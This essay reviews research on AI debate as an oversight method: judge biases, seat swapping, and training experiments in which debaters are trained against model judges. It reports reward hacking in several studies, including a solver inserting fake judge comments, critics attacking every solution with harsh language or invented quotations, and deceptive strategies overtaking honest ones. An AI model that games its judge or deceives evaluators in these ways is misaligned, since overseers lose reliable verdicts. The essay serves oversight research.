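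Training the smaller model in the tournament made its own moral verdicts more consistent. On ambiguous scenarios, swapping the options changed 6.6% of its verdicts, down from 14.3%. But its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and it accepted a user's framing of a problem more often. It also became less consistent as a judge of other people's arguments, leaving 47.3% of pairs undecided.

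Agreement doesn't prove that *b* is zero either. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models chose between a piece of machine-learning research and a copy with a planted flaw. Even when they chose correctly in both orders, swapping the two versions often changed their stated confidence and the length of their reasoning. A model can also have a visible position bias and still understand the content well. Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the most visible biases, but when it chose correctly, its explanation identified the flaw 92% of the time.

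### Swapping who speaks first

Swapping the sides of a finished transcript leaves the margin *m* unchanged, but making the other side speak first can change it. If the margin is *m*₁ when the true side opens and *m*₂ when it replies, the log-odds for the true answer are *m*₁ + *b* and *m*₂ − *b*, ignoring any answer pull. Half their difference is *b* + (*m*₁ − *m*₂)/2, which combines the judge's preference for the first speaker, *b*, with the effect of speaking order on the arguments.

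The two effects can offset each other. Suppose the honest debater argues better in reply, with a margin of 1.5 when replying and 0.5 when opening, and the judge gives the first speaker a bonus of 0.5. The log-odds are then 1 in both debates, so speaking order seems not to matter.

In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) measured how much speaking order changes a conversation. Two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model took turns answering a multiple-choice question. They could change their answers over four rounds, and the majority in the last round decided the group's answer. The researchers ran the same questions with the stronger model speaking before the weaker pair and then after them, using ten combinations of models and four benchmarks.

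When the stronger and weaker models had disagreed beforehand and the group settled on one of their two answers, the stronger model's answer prevailed 79.8% of the time if that model spoke first and 58.8% if it spoke last. Final accuracy was 68.8% and 66.4%, respectively. Influence changed much more than accuracy, partly because it is measured only on the disputed questions, about 45% of the total.

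This experiment had no judge, so its result doesn't measure *b*. The agents influenced one another, and every agent after the first had read another agent's answer before giving its own. When Xu and colleagues prompted the stronger agent to be less agreeable, it regained 9.6 points of influence in the last position, and accuracy rose by 1.6 points. This suggests some of the first speaker's advantage came from later speakers giving in. A debater with an assigned answer can't switch sides, but may still concede points or argue on the opponent's terms.

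Xu and colleagues also cite an experiment that rearranged viewpoints the agents had already written independently, in which the later viewpoints had more influence. Speaking early and being read late may therefore both be advantages, and a test of one wouldn't reveal the other.

This difference also complicates comparisons between debate experiments. Khan and colleagues swapped the sides within the same debates, while Kenton and colleagues generated new debates for the reverse order. New debates are better for averaging out every effect of speaking order, including the last speaker's chance to rebut without an answer, while reusing the old transcript is better for measuring the judge's *b*. But when debaters take turns, experimenters can swap only the labels and the order of the candidates in an existing transcript, because rearranging the speeches would put replies before the claims they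 answer.

### Speaking at the same time

Debaters can write each round's speeches simultaneously, as Khan and colleagues had them do. Kovařík and Carey don't consider unfairness from speaking order a direct concern, because it is easy to randomize the order or make the speeches simultaneous. With simultaneous speeches, however, both closing speeches go unanswered. This is fair to the two seats, but if a bold claim that can't be answered helps a falsehood more than the truth, the false answer has an advantage in every debate. A final round in which neither side may raise new points would reduce this risk.

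The judge must still read the speeches in some order, so it may still have a *b* for printed order or labels. The debaters also read them in some order. In *Let Models Speak Ciphers* (Pham, Liu and colleagues, 2023), two models revised their answers after seeing each other's. Whether a model read its own answer first or last made almost no difference if both ran at similar temperatures, but it could matter a good deal if the temperatures were far apart. Khan and colleagues showed each debater its own arguments first, which treats the two alike.

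### Exchanging the debaters' answers

An assignment swap instead corrects for the answers a debater is given, which partly determine its win rate because some are easier to defend. To rank debaters by persuasiveness, Khan and colleagues had each pair argue every question twice, exchanging answers the second time, and averaged the results. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, used the same swap in tournaments between different debating instructions for one model.

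Suppose debater X has a 0.5 log-odds advantage over debater Y whichever answer it defends, and *m* − *δ* is 1. X wins 82% of the time with the true answer and 38% with the false one, for an average of 60%. The average is above 50% exactly when X is the better debater, so the comparison is fair.

Now suppose *m* − *δ* is −1, so that the judge favours the false answer. X wins 38% of the time with the true answer and 82% with the false one, which again averages 60%. The ranking is the same whether the judge leans toward the truth or equally far toward a falsehood. But the false answer is still easier to defend. It wins 73% of the time between two equally good debaters, so both would pick it if they could choose.

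We can see this difference only if we know which answers are true. Khan and colleagues knew, and calculated separate ratings for debaters defending correct and incorrect answers. Models had higher ratings when defending correct answers, and this advantage grew with their overall rating. On these reading-comprehension questions, *m* − *δ* was therefore positive on average. Averaged win rates could not have shown this, because they would have looked equally good with a judge who favoured falsehoods.

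The swap is fair only if nothing else changes with the answer. Khan and colleagues advise giving both debaters the same instructions, because a model is more likely to concede if its instructions reveal that its answer is wrong. Different instructions might also give the judge hints. The speaking order must also be balanced. Reedi and colleagues had debaters speak in turn, and in that format a debater who opened both debates would keep any first-speaker advantage after the swap. Covering every combination of answer and turn takes four debates per question.

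### When a random seat isn't enough

Randomizing seats cancels the seat bias only if going first helps both answers equally. Suppose *m* is 1 and there is no ordinary answer pull, but the first seat adds 0.5 to the log-odds of the true answer and 3 to those of the false one. The true answer then wins 82% of the time when it goes first and 12% when it goes second, an average of 47%. Honest play is no longer an equilibrium, even though each answer is equally likely to go first. Counting only verdicts that agree across both orders decides 26% of cases and lowers accuracy further, to 38%. Randomizing also doesn't remove the apparent answer pull described earlier, which is 1.25 here.

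The toss should also come after both debaters have committed to their answers, as in Kovařík and Carey's example with numerical answers. Commitment also helped the honest player in the digit experiment by Irving and colleagues. The judge in that experiment saw only four pixels, and its accuracy was 48.2% with random pixels and 85.2% in debate.

Debaters who have committed to their answers can still adapt their arguments. A debater that learns before the debate that it will speak last can save its boldest claim for the end. Printed order and labels can be randomized after the speeches are finished, so debaters can't adapt to them. Speaking order must be set before the debate starts, and the second speaker will know its position because the opponent has already spoken.

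Some roles can't be exchanged, such as those of a generator and a critic who always speaks last. Suppose the judge gives the last speaker a bonus of 1.5. With a margin of 1, the judge accepts 38% of correct solutions and rejects 92% of wrong ones. If half the solutions are correct, overall accuracy is 65%, the same as with two debaters in random seats. But random seating gives each true answer a 65% chance of winning before the seats are assigned, while fixed roles leave every correct solution with a 38% chance, however often the game is played. Having the two models take turns as generator and critic makes it fair to compare them, but the judge still favors the critic.

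## How training debaters can make a harmless bias harmful

A judge's preference for long speeches, emphatic language or the last word does little harm as long as it helps the true and false answers equally. Training the debaters can make it help the false answer more. This happens if a liar can exploit the preference more easily than an honest debater can, if it helps a role that always argues for the same verdict, if debaters exploit it instead of presenting evidence, or if they steer toward questions that the judge gets wrong.

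### Extra words that cost a liar less

Suppose every extra hundred words adds 0.6 to the log-odds of the side that writes them, and the margin *m* is 1.

| Extra words written by the false side | Log-odds for the true answer | True answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 73% |
| 50 | 0.7 | 67% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 200 | −0.2 | 45% |

As before, equal additions on both sides change nothing. Once the false side writes more than about 167 extra words, it wins most debates. At 200 extra words, a debater facing an honest opponent wins 55% of the time by lying and 50% by telling the truth, so honest play is no longer an equilibrium. A cap that limits the difference to 50 words makes honesty the better strategy again, even though the judge still likes long speeches just as much.

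Whether training opens such a gap depends on how much effort each side needs to write more. At any point in a debate, another word is worth the same to both sides, because whatever one side gains, the other loses. If adding words also takes both sides the same effort, their speeches will be equally long. But an honest debater has to find more true facts to add, while a liar can invent claims. Suppose the effort needed for another hundred words rises in proportion to the padding already written, and the liar needs half as much effort as the honest debater for the same amount of padding. Each side keeps writing until more words would take more effort than they are worth, so the liar ends up with twice as much padding. If the honest debater adds 200 words, the liar adds 400, which produces the gap of 200 in the table.

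Adding false claims could also put a debater at a disadvantage, because every invented fact gives the opponent something to refute. Irving and colleagues hoped debate would work this way. A little evidence suggests that wrong answers tend to be longer even when nobody rewards length. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) looked at copies of a small Qwen model that discussed mathematics problems over several rounds, and found that their wrong responses were consistently longer than their correct ones. Accuracy also fell as the discussion went on, perhaps because the long wrong solutions took up most of the shared text. However, these models had no judge to persuade, and a model may simply write more on problems that are hard for it.

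### A critic who always says "incorrect"

If a critic always attacks the solution, a judge's bias toward the critic is also a bias toward the verdict "incorrect", and training can increase this bias. Suppose the log-odds that the judge accepts a solution are 1 if the solution is correct and −1 if it is wrong, and the critic learns tricks that subtract *k* from both.

| Critic's bonus *k* | Judge accepts a correct solution | Judge accepts a wrong solution | Generator's gain from being correct |
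|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 27% | 46 points |
| 1.5 | 38% | 8% | 30 points |
| 3 | 12% | 2% | 10 points |
| 5 | 1.8% | 0.2% | 1.6 points |

The false verdict on a correct solution is "incorrect", so the critic's bonus is a truth-correlated error on every correct solution. The verdicts soon become useless as labels. At *k* = 3, the judge rejects 88% of correct solutions. But as with a seat bonus, the generator's incentive to be correct shrinks without ever reversing, so a trained generator could keep improving for some time after individual verdicts have stopped being informative.

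### Emphasis in place of evidence

A word limit stops debaters from competing over length, but they still choose how to use their words. Suppose each speech has room for three 50-word blocks. A block of evidence adds 0.6 to the true side's log-odds but only 0.2 to the false side's, because the false side has less evidence to offer. If both sides fill their speeches with evidence, the true side's margin is 1.8 − 0.6 = 1.2, and it wins 77% of the time.

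If the judge also responds to confident assertion, which adds 0.5 per block whichever side uses it, the false side switches from evidence to assertion. The true side keeps using evidence, but its margin falls to 0.3, which gives it a 57% chance of winning. If assertion instead adds 0.7 per block, it is worth more than evidence to both sides, so both use only assertion and the true side wins half the time.

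In this example, the judge's preference for assertion can't by itself push the true answer below 50%, but it removes the margin that protected the truth against other errors. An answer pull of 0.2 toward the falsehood would have done no harm at a margin of 1.2. When both debaters only assert, however, the same pull makes lying the better strategy.

### Steering toward the judge's mistakes

Debaters can also leave the judge's biases unchanged and change which claims the judge has to decide. Suppose a judge errs on 1% of claims and a debater can rest a case on any of 50. If the errors are independent, the judge has about a 40% chance of being wrong on at least one of those claims, and about an 87% chance if there are 200. If the judge favours familiar answers, for example, a debater defending a falsehood will pick claims on which the familiar answer is false.

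One protocol makes such steering part of the rules. In prover–estimator debate, the prover breaks a claim into sub-claims, the estimator assigns each a probability, and the prover continues with the sub-claim whose probability it thinks is most wrong. This is meant to expose the estimator's mistakes so that training can correct them. When Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models this way in *When Debate Fails*, the agents instead exploited the estimator's weaknesses or stopped exchanging useful information. Their models had only about a billion parameters and could have failed for many reasons, so this is weak evidence against the protocol. In ordinary debate training the judge is fixed, so exposing its mistakes doesn't correct them.

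### Alice, Bob and a frozen judge

The most thorough experiment on these problems is reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026). In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another model's verdicts supply the reward. Kenton and colleagues trained one model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family to play both Alice, the solver, and Bob, the critic. The judge was a smaller, frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Alice's problems resembled those of a hard American school competition, and the judge could solve about two thirds of them on its own. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon overtook the judge. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

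In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem. The paper attributes this to the judge's preference for length. In a blog post about the work, Kenton and colleagues add that accuracy collapsed during training. The critic example above explains why Alice would stop improving when Bob nearly always wins, but not why she would get worse. Alice and Bob shared weights, so what Bob learned may have interfered with Alice's mathematics.

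The researchers then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and penalised Bob for going over. Alice's solutions had no word limit. For comparison, they also trained Alice without a critic, and trained her with rewards based on the correct answers.

| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Alice and the judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Alice, Bob and the judge | 74.7% |
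| Verified answers | 77.3% |

The critic therefore closed 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers. Without a critic, Alice's reward kept rising after her accuracy had peaked and begun to fall, and the judge's verdicts lost much of their correlation with the truth. With a critic, her accuracy stayed near its peak, and the verdicts stayed correlated with the truth for much longer. On a task without known answers, nobody could tell when accuracy had peaked, so staying near the peak matters more than the two extra points suggest.

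The two points are less secure. They come from four runs with a critic and three without, and Kenton and colleagues counted repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They acknowledge that this makes the comparison look more certain than it is. Training with two players also used a learning rate a quarter as large, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions, so slower learning could also have delayed the hacking. Training Alice alone at the slower rate would show how much of the benefit came from Bob.

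### What the players learned

Without a critic, Alice learned to add fake comments from the judge or from Bob. These appeared in about 90% of her solutions when training was 30% complete and in almost all of them by 60%. Over the run, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. When Bob took part, Alice still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed, but the fake comments did not become common.

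Bob learned to point out steps that Alice had skipped or failed to justify, and also to quibble over the wording of the problems. The standard instructions asked him to confirm correct solutions. He often did early in training, but by the end he rarely did, whichever instructions he had. One would expect this when conceding lowers his reward. In the runs with a 150-word limit, he used bold text and stronger language and occasionally dominated the game, though Alice's accuracy stayed stable.

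Part of the problem seems to be convincing the judge of the truth. In a side experiment with known answers, Bob learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. When his reward instead depended on convincing the judge of the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may have been too noisy to learn from or too resistant to changing its first assessment.

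Another side experiment suggests why tricks can displace skill. The researchers trained on a fifth of the problems and measured how well the learning carried over to new ones. The smaller set hurt training on correct answers much more than it hurt training against the judge. They suggest that the judge makes the same exploitable errors on every problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. A model that discovers such an error on a few problems can exploit it on the others, so even a small number of hackable problems may do a lot of harm.

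### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. The judge's verdicts deteriorated fastest without a critic, more slowly with one, and most slowly when Alice could also answer Bob's critique. With the rebuttal, Alice was nearly as accurate under the weakened judge as she was under the standard judge with a single critique. A rebuttal had not helped under the standard judge.

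With a rebuttal, Bob no longer speaks last, which should reduce a bias toward the final speaker. The rebuttal also gives the judge more mathematics to read, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Bob bluffed, invented quotations from Alice's solution and accused her of misreading the problem, and Alice answered in capital letters. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematical details when it had read both Bob's argument and Alice's rebuttal.

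In one variant, the researchers instructed Bob to mislead the weakened judge. Bob kept inventing errors until the end of training, and the verdicts became less reliable, but Alice's accuracy still improved about as much as before. This would happen if the invented errors hurt correct and wrong solutions alike, as in the critic example.

In a preliminary test without a critic, the researchers showed the judge two of Alice's solutions to the same problem and rewarded only the one it preferred. They hoped that a correct solution would make the flaws of a wrong one easier to see, but Alice learned to hack this judge faster than one who saw a single solution, with the number of judgments held equal. The paper does not analyse this result in detail. If Alice solves 70% of problems, at least 58% of such pairs contain two correct solutions or two wrong ones. Correctness can't separate the solutions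 in those pairs, so style decides the whole reward. A judge who marks solutions one at a time can accept both of the correct ones.

### Better answers, worse verdicts

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) obtained a more mixed result at about the same time. In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, they trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on the harder levels of MATH, a standard set of competition problems. A proposer gave a solution and a critic attacked it. In the longer version, the proposer then replied and the critic spoke again. The judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B in some runs and the Qwen model itself in others.

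The proposer became more accurate in every run. With the weak judge, debate did better than training the proposer against the judge alone but worse than training on correct answers, as the researchers had predicted. But after the first 50 steps of the longer version, the weak judge's verdicts got much worse, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotional language. Sometimes it agreed with the proposer at first, then attacked the solution in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. The stronger judge's verdicts also got worse, but more slowly.

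The proposer improved even though the judge rejected most of its correct work, partly because of how the training algorithm used rewards. For each problem, the algorithm collected eight attempts and compared the proposer's reward on each with the average of the eight, so a loss shared by all eight had no effect on what the proposer learned. Training still favoured correct solutions as long as the judge rejected them even slightly less often than wrong ones.

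Wells and colleagues blame their rules, under which the critic always gains from a verdict of "incorrect" and has the last word. They suggest simultaneous final statements, or penalising the critic when the proposer can show that a criticism is spurious, but they don't know whether these changes would work or merely lead to subtler tricks. Their plots show one random seed, and they tuned the instructions for debate more carefully than those for the proposer alone, so the improvement in accuracy needs replication. The critic's behaviour is easier to believe because the transcripts show it directly.

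How much this matters depends on what the debate is for. Kenton and colleagues intend to keep only Alice's first answer after training. They compare Bob, the critic, to a defence attorney who argues as hard as he can whether or not his client is guilty, and they consider it acceptable for Bob to lie if this makes Alice more accurate. The same critic would be a serious problem for anyone who relies on the verdicts to label answers.

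### The more hopeful result of 2024

Before anyone had trained strong models in this way, Khan and colleagues found that the more persuasive their debaters were, the more often a judge reading a debate between two equally good copies picked the correct answer. This held for judges whose preferences were not used to choose the speeches.

Khan and colleagues found the opposite for consultants, which are single models arguing unopposed. Extra persuasiveness helped consultants more when they were defending the wrong answer, so the judge's accuracy fell. With the same kind of model judge, accuracy was 76% for debate and 54% for consultancy, so having an opponent evidently mattered, at least on these reading-comprehension questions.

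The rules of that experiment, including equal roles, a strict word limit, marked quotations and assigned answers, blocked most of the ways that training could make a harmless bias harmful. The result is good evidence that a balanced debate can withstand moderate pressure to persuade, but we can infer little from it about strong pressure in an unbalanced debate.

In a small follow-up, Reedi and colleagues evolved debating instructions over 20 generations, keeping those that won the most debates. In the run they plot, strategies based on rational argument led for most of the time, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two generations. The judge's accuracy on new questions still rose with the strategies' ratings, but the evolution stopped there, so nobody knows whether accuracy would have kept rising.

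### Does the critic need training?

If the benefit comes from facing any criticism at all, it may not require a trained critic. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of N optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) tested this by simulating the pressure of training. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker judge scored every pairing of a solution with one of its critiques. From these scores, the researchers could calculate which solution a proposer would submit if, for example, it kept the best of 20 against a critic that kept the most damaging of ten critiques. The main experiments covered 28 questions in programming, grid puzzles and formal proofs.

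On the programming questions, selecting solutions for the judge's approval without a critic raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. With a single unselected critique added, selection raised accuracy instead. Selecting the critiques as well made no significant difference. Letting the proposer reply helped on programming and grid puzzles but reduced accuracy on formal proofs. On the grid puzzles, selection without a critic raised accuracy by about 20 points, so hacking was not inevitable even then.

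Despite the average result, stronger selection of critiques helped on programming questions where the critic could work out an input on which the program fails. The judge had a 59% chance of accepting one wrong program after reading a weak critique, and no chance after reading a strong one. The program used a formula for the average length of a random walk. In the strong critique, the critic picked a small case where the formula gives 6 and claimed that the right value is 4. The right value is 5, so the formula and the critic were both wrong. (The walk starts in the middle of three points in a row. It reaches one end after one step and needs four more on average to reach the other.) The judge correctly rejected the program after reading a confident but mistaken counterexample, and a critic could as easily have used one like it against a correct program.

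In a follow-up comment on the post, one of the researchers said that averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, while picking the most damaging critique added little in most settings. This fits the earlier distinction between kinds of error, since averaging reduces variation between critiques without rewarding the critic for finding tricks.

### Why the experiments disagree

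Kenton and colleagues report the opposite result from preliminary tests, in which training against a fixed critic did no better than training without a critic. The results may differ because selection and training apply pressure differently. Choosing the best of 20 samples can only find outputs that the model already produces fairly often, and it starts afresh on each question. Training lasts for many steps and can build a habit that works on every question, such as Alice's impersonation of the judge. Over those steps, a proposer may also learn what a fixed critic tends to miss. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't detect tricks that carry over between questions.

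The difference between the two training experiments is harder to explain, because in both the critic always attacked and usually spoke last. Kenton and colleagues point to problem difficulty. The Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems, so its critic would often have had no real error to find and could win only by discrediting correct work. On harder problems, a critic has more chances to win honestly. Wells and colleagues would still expect similar trouble on other tasks, because the rules reward discrediting correct work regardless of difficulty.

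The length limits probably mattered too. Wells and colleagues allowed up to 768 tokens (several hundred words) per turn, while Bob had at most 150 words. The judges also differed. The critics that Elasky and colleagues tested helped only judges who checked their claims, and Llama 3.1 8B seems to have been swayed by strong language without much checking.

No experiment has yet changed these conditions one at a time. The closest comparison is between Kenton and colleagues' runs with and without a word limit, where debate's success depended on the limit. They regard judge hacking as the default outcome of debate training unless something restrains the players. But a critic limited to 150 words may be unable to explain a subtle error.

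### When rare errors fill the debate

Word limits don't stop debaters from steering a debate toward questions the judge gets wrong. In his 2025 post for UK AISI, Geoffrey Irving, the first author of the original debate paper, asks what can be done when a judge makes few errors but nobody knows where they are. He assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a share ε of questions, but that share depends on which questions are counted. For example, a person may be wrong about 1% of the questions people normally receive, while trained debaters draw half of their questions from that 1%. The judge is then wrong about half the time in those debates, though just as accurate as before on ordinary questions.

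In Irving's proposal, Alice defends a statement in a debate and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may mark up to a fraction ε of the questions in advance. If the judge is asked a marked question, Bob can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes.

This protects against a lying Alice because, if her case works only when the judge is wrong about certain questions, those questions make up at most ε of the total, and Bob can mark them all and fill in the correct answers. The debate then runs as if the judge never erred, and Alice loses. But Bob can also use this power against a true statement. If Alice's whole case rests on one small group of questions, he can mark that group and overwrite the answers, so she needs a case that survives any such attack. With an ε of 1%, she would be safe if she had three separate arguments, each sufficient on its own and each resting on a different 0.5% of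 questions, because Bob could spoil only two of them. Irving's general result is that, if the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when some argument for her statement is robust to errors on a share ε of questions. He is less sure what happens when the debaters have realistic limits.

Bob's list of marked questions would be too long to write down, so Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate begins. Whenever a question comes up, the referee asks Cliff whether he would mark it, then resets him so that he can't adapt to earlier questions. The referee also asks him about a random sample of questions to check that he stays within his allowance. If the allowance is 1% and Cliff marks 15 questions out of 300, he is clearly over it. For the scheme to work, Cliff must have worked out before the debate which answers he will want to change anywhere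 in it, which Irving concedes could be very hard.

### How large should ε be?

In a comment on the post, the cryptographer Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose ε. Irving wants assumptions about people that experiments can verify, but for many of the questions debate is meant for, we have no correct answers to compare a person's answers with.

His other objection concerns which statements have robust arguments. He imagines replacing the human judge with an oracle that can always correctly determine whether a computer program will eventually stop. Alice and Bob debate one particular program. The oracle's possible answers about that program are a tiny fraction of its possible answers about all programs, so Bob can mark all of them. Alice can then win only if she can prove her answer without the oracle. Dai was unsure how far the analogy applies to people. It would apply to a debate about an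 obscure chemical reaction, for example, if questions bearing on that reaction make up less than ε of everything people normally ask.

Designers could avoid this by measuring ε against the questions that trained debaters send to the judge. Questions about the reaction would then be a large share of the total, and Bob could overwrite only a few of them. But the designers would have to assume that the judge is nearly always right on questions that the debaters may have chosen because the judge gets them wrong.

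Irving replied only to the question of how to choose ε, and offered two approaches. The first is to compare ordinary answers with more accurate ones, which can sometimes be obtained with more resources, such as a team of experts with plenty of time. This gives some idea of the error rate, but it also requires knowing the distribution of questions, which Irving said is hard. The comparison would miss any error that the experts share with everyone else. The second is to raise ε until debate stops being useful for the task, then lower it a little. Irving said this option "isn't amazing". It finds the largest ε at which debate is still useful, but the judge's real error rate may be larger.

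Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, pointed out that people err for different reasons. Tired or hurried judges make mostly random mistakes, while manipulated judges make mistakes in a predictable direction. If training makes debaters better at manipulation, the error rate measured before training could be lower than the rate after it.

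## Judges who already believe one of the answers

The simplest reason a judge might favour a false answer is that they believed it before the debate. In the equation, this belief is an answer pull, *δ*, so swapping the debaters' seats does not remove it. Whether debate can overcome the belief depends on how the judge treats the arguments.

### Three ways a belief can affect the verdict

A prior is what a judge believes before hearing any arguments, and having one is not a mistake. Someone who thinks a bridge is safe because it has stood for eighty years has a good reason, but news of a cracked girder should still change their mind. Suppose a judge thinks the false answer is 80% likely, which is a *δ* of 1.39. If each round of debate gives the true answer a net advantage of 0.5, and the judge weighs it correctly, the true answer is ahead after three rounds. The judge counts the prior only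 once, while *m* grows as long as the debaters have new evidence.

Belief bias is the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable, whether or not the reasoning supports it. A judge with this bias counts the prior again with every argument. If the bias gives the false side an extra 0.3 each round, the true side's net gain per round falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and the true side needs seven rounds to get ahead.

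A judge engaged in motivated reasoning examines unwelcome evidence more harshly than welcome evidence. Suppose that in each round the true side's evidence should count for 1.0 and the false side's for 0.5. A judge who favors the false answer accepts all of the false side's evidence but only a share *w* of the true side's, so the true side's margin changes by *w* − 0.5 per round. The table shows the chance that a judge with the same prior picks the true answer.

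| Share of unwelcome evidence accepted | No debate | Three rounds | Six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 53% | 83% |
| 80% | 20% | 38% | 60% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 30% | 20% | 12% | 7% |

Motivated reasoning therefore lowers *m* and leaves *δ* in place. Below a share of 50%, *m* is negative and each extra round makes the verdict worse. The break-even share is the strength of the false side's evidence divided by the strength of the true side's. A longer debate of the same quality can't help a judge below the break-even share, but stronger evidence for the truth can, because it lowers that share.

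### Syllogisms and capital punishment

The standard demonstration of belief bias is by Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the Conflict between Logic and Belief in Syllogistic Reasoning*. They asked students whether a conclusion followed logically from two premises. Take the premises "no addictive things are inexpensive" and "some cigarettes are inexpensive". The conclusion "some addictive things are not cigarettes" is believable but doesn't follow. What does follow is that some cigarettes are not addictive, which is hard to believe. Across their experiments, students accepted the conclusions at these rates:

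| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

Students accepted invalid arguments for believable conclusions more often than valid arguments for unbelievable ones. Validity raised the log-odds of acceptance by 2.4 for unbelievable conclusions but only 1.2 for believable ones, as if people checked the logic less carefully when they already believed the conclusion. Dube, Rotello and Heit (2010), in *Assessing the Belief Bias Effect with ROCs*, argue that this difference comes from how the earlier work measured accuracy, and that belief only makes people more willing to say "valid". If they are right, belief bias within a single argument gives believable conclusions a fixed advantage without reducing the judge's ability to tell valid logic from invalid.

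The best-known experiment on motivated reasoning is in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979). Lord and his colleagues chose 24 students who supported capital punishment and 24 who opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it doesn't. Both groups thought the study supporting their own view was more convincing and better conducted, and after reading both studies, they reported that their views had become more extreme.

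The finding of unequal scrutiny has held up better than the finding of polarization. The students had reported their own change in views, and later researchers who measured attitudes before and after reading often found no polarization. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, ran three large survey experiments, one of them on capital punishment, and found no sign that unwelcome evidence pushed people the other way. This suggests that most people discount unwelcome evidence without rejecting it entirely. That is encouraging for debate, but a judge who starts with the wrong answer and heavily discounts the evidence against it can still move further from the truth when the other side also presents evidence.

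### When the liar opens with what the judge believes

In their 2018 proposal, Irving and colleagues worried that if Alice opens with a false statement the judge already believes, Bob might not be able to change the judge's mind. A debate follows only one line of argument, and Bob's may need premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. Bob would then have to spend the debate defending a premise that Alice knows is true.

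They suggest remedies including a majority vote among randomly chosen judges, more weight for judges who do well on independent tests, and practice. They also cite evidence that people score higher on science tests when the instructions ask what is known instead of what they believe. If none of this works, it might be enough to know which questions people can't judge and avoid those questions.

Irving and colleagues add that skilled debaters would try to influence belief bias. An honest debater would look for premises the judge already accepts, or present unwelcome evidence in a way that makes the judge less defensive. A dishonest one would encourage the judge to distrust that evidence. In the example above, they would be trying to move *w* in opposite directions. Whether this helps or hurts debate depends on whether belief bias is easier to reduce or to amplify.

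They also propose choosing questions on which people's unaided answers are biased, then comparing debates of one, two and three steps. This would be a useful test, because the results should change differently with debate length if judges have a fixed prior than if they engage in motivated reasoning. Experiments since then have mostly compared judgments before and after a debate of one fixed length.

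### Debaters who think they know the judge's view

Debaters can exploit a judge's belief only if they know or guess what it is. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), debaters saw a persona for the judge and often switched to the side that suited it. The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, didn't see the persona and was told to stay objective, so the experiment can't show whether adapting to a judge's belief wins debates.

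The questions were 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion on which each model had given a consistent answer. Models won more often when defending their own answer than when opposing it. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying convincingly is hard. But when they asked GPT-5-chat to compare individual arguments, it rated those against a model's own belief as clearer and more relevant.

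One explanation for both results is that the judge shared many of the debaters' beliefs. Language models learn from similar text, and developers train them toward similar values. A debater arguing for its own view would then often be arguing for the judge's view too, and could win with worse arguments.

The judge had stable leanings. In debates with simultaneous speeches, it picked the same stance 84.5% of the time over 24 verdicts on each question. If this figure is the share of verdicts for the stance it picked more often, coin tosses would give about 58%. The researchers think the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role, but some dilemmas also have a side that is easier to defend. Without correct answers, the data can't separate a large *δ* from a large *m*.

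### Believers and sceptics on COVID-19

Two experiments with people used questions with correct answers. In the first, reported in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) screened 650 people and selected 34 with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. These judges decided whether claims about the disease were true. The claims came from a set of 121 that experts had checked against journal articles. One was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks, which even a firm supporter of masks might get wrong.

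In the debates, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite verdicts over three rounds, and the judge could question them. In consultancy, one copy argued for a verdict that was correct half the time. The table shows the judges' accuracy before and after.

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

The paper's summary reports that debate improved accuracy by 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics. These figures are differences in final accuracy between debate and consultancy, and the 4.7-point difference was not statistically significant. Debate itself raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. The difference was larger for mainstream judges mainly because consultancy made them less accurate.

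The two groups were almost equally accurate before any debate, so a person's general view of the pandemic predicted little about whether they would get a particular claim right. Comparing the groups is therefore a weak test of how debate handles a judge's prior belief. A judge's first answer to the claim, and their confidence in it, are a better measure of that belief.

| Confidence in first answer | Kept a right answer | Corrected a wrong answer |
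|---|---|---|
| Low (0–40) | 88% | 62% |
| Moderate (40–70) | 80% | 50% |
| Strong (70–100) | 87% | 33% |

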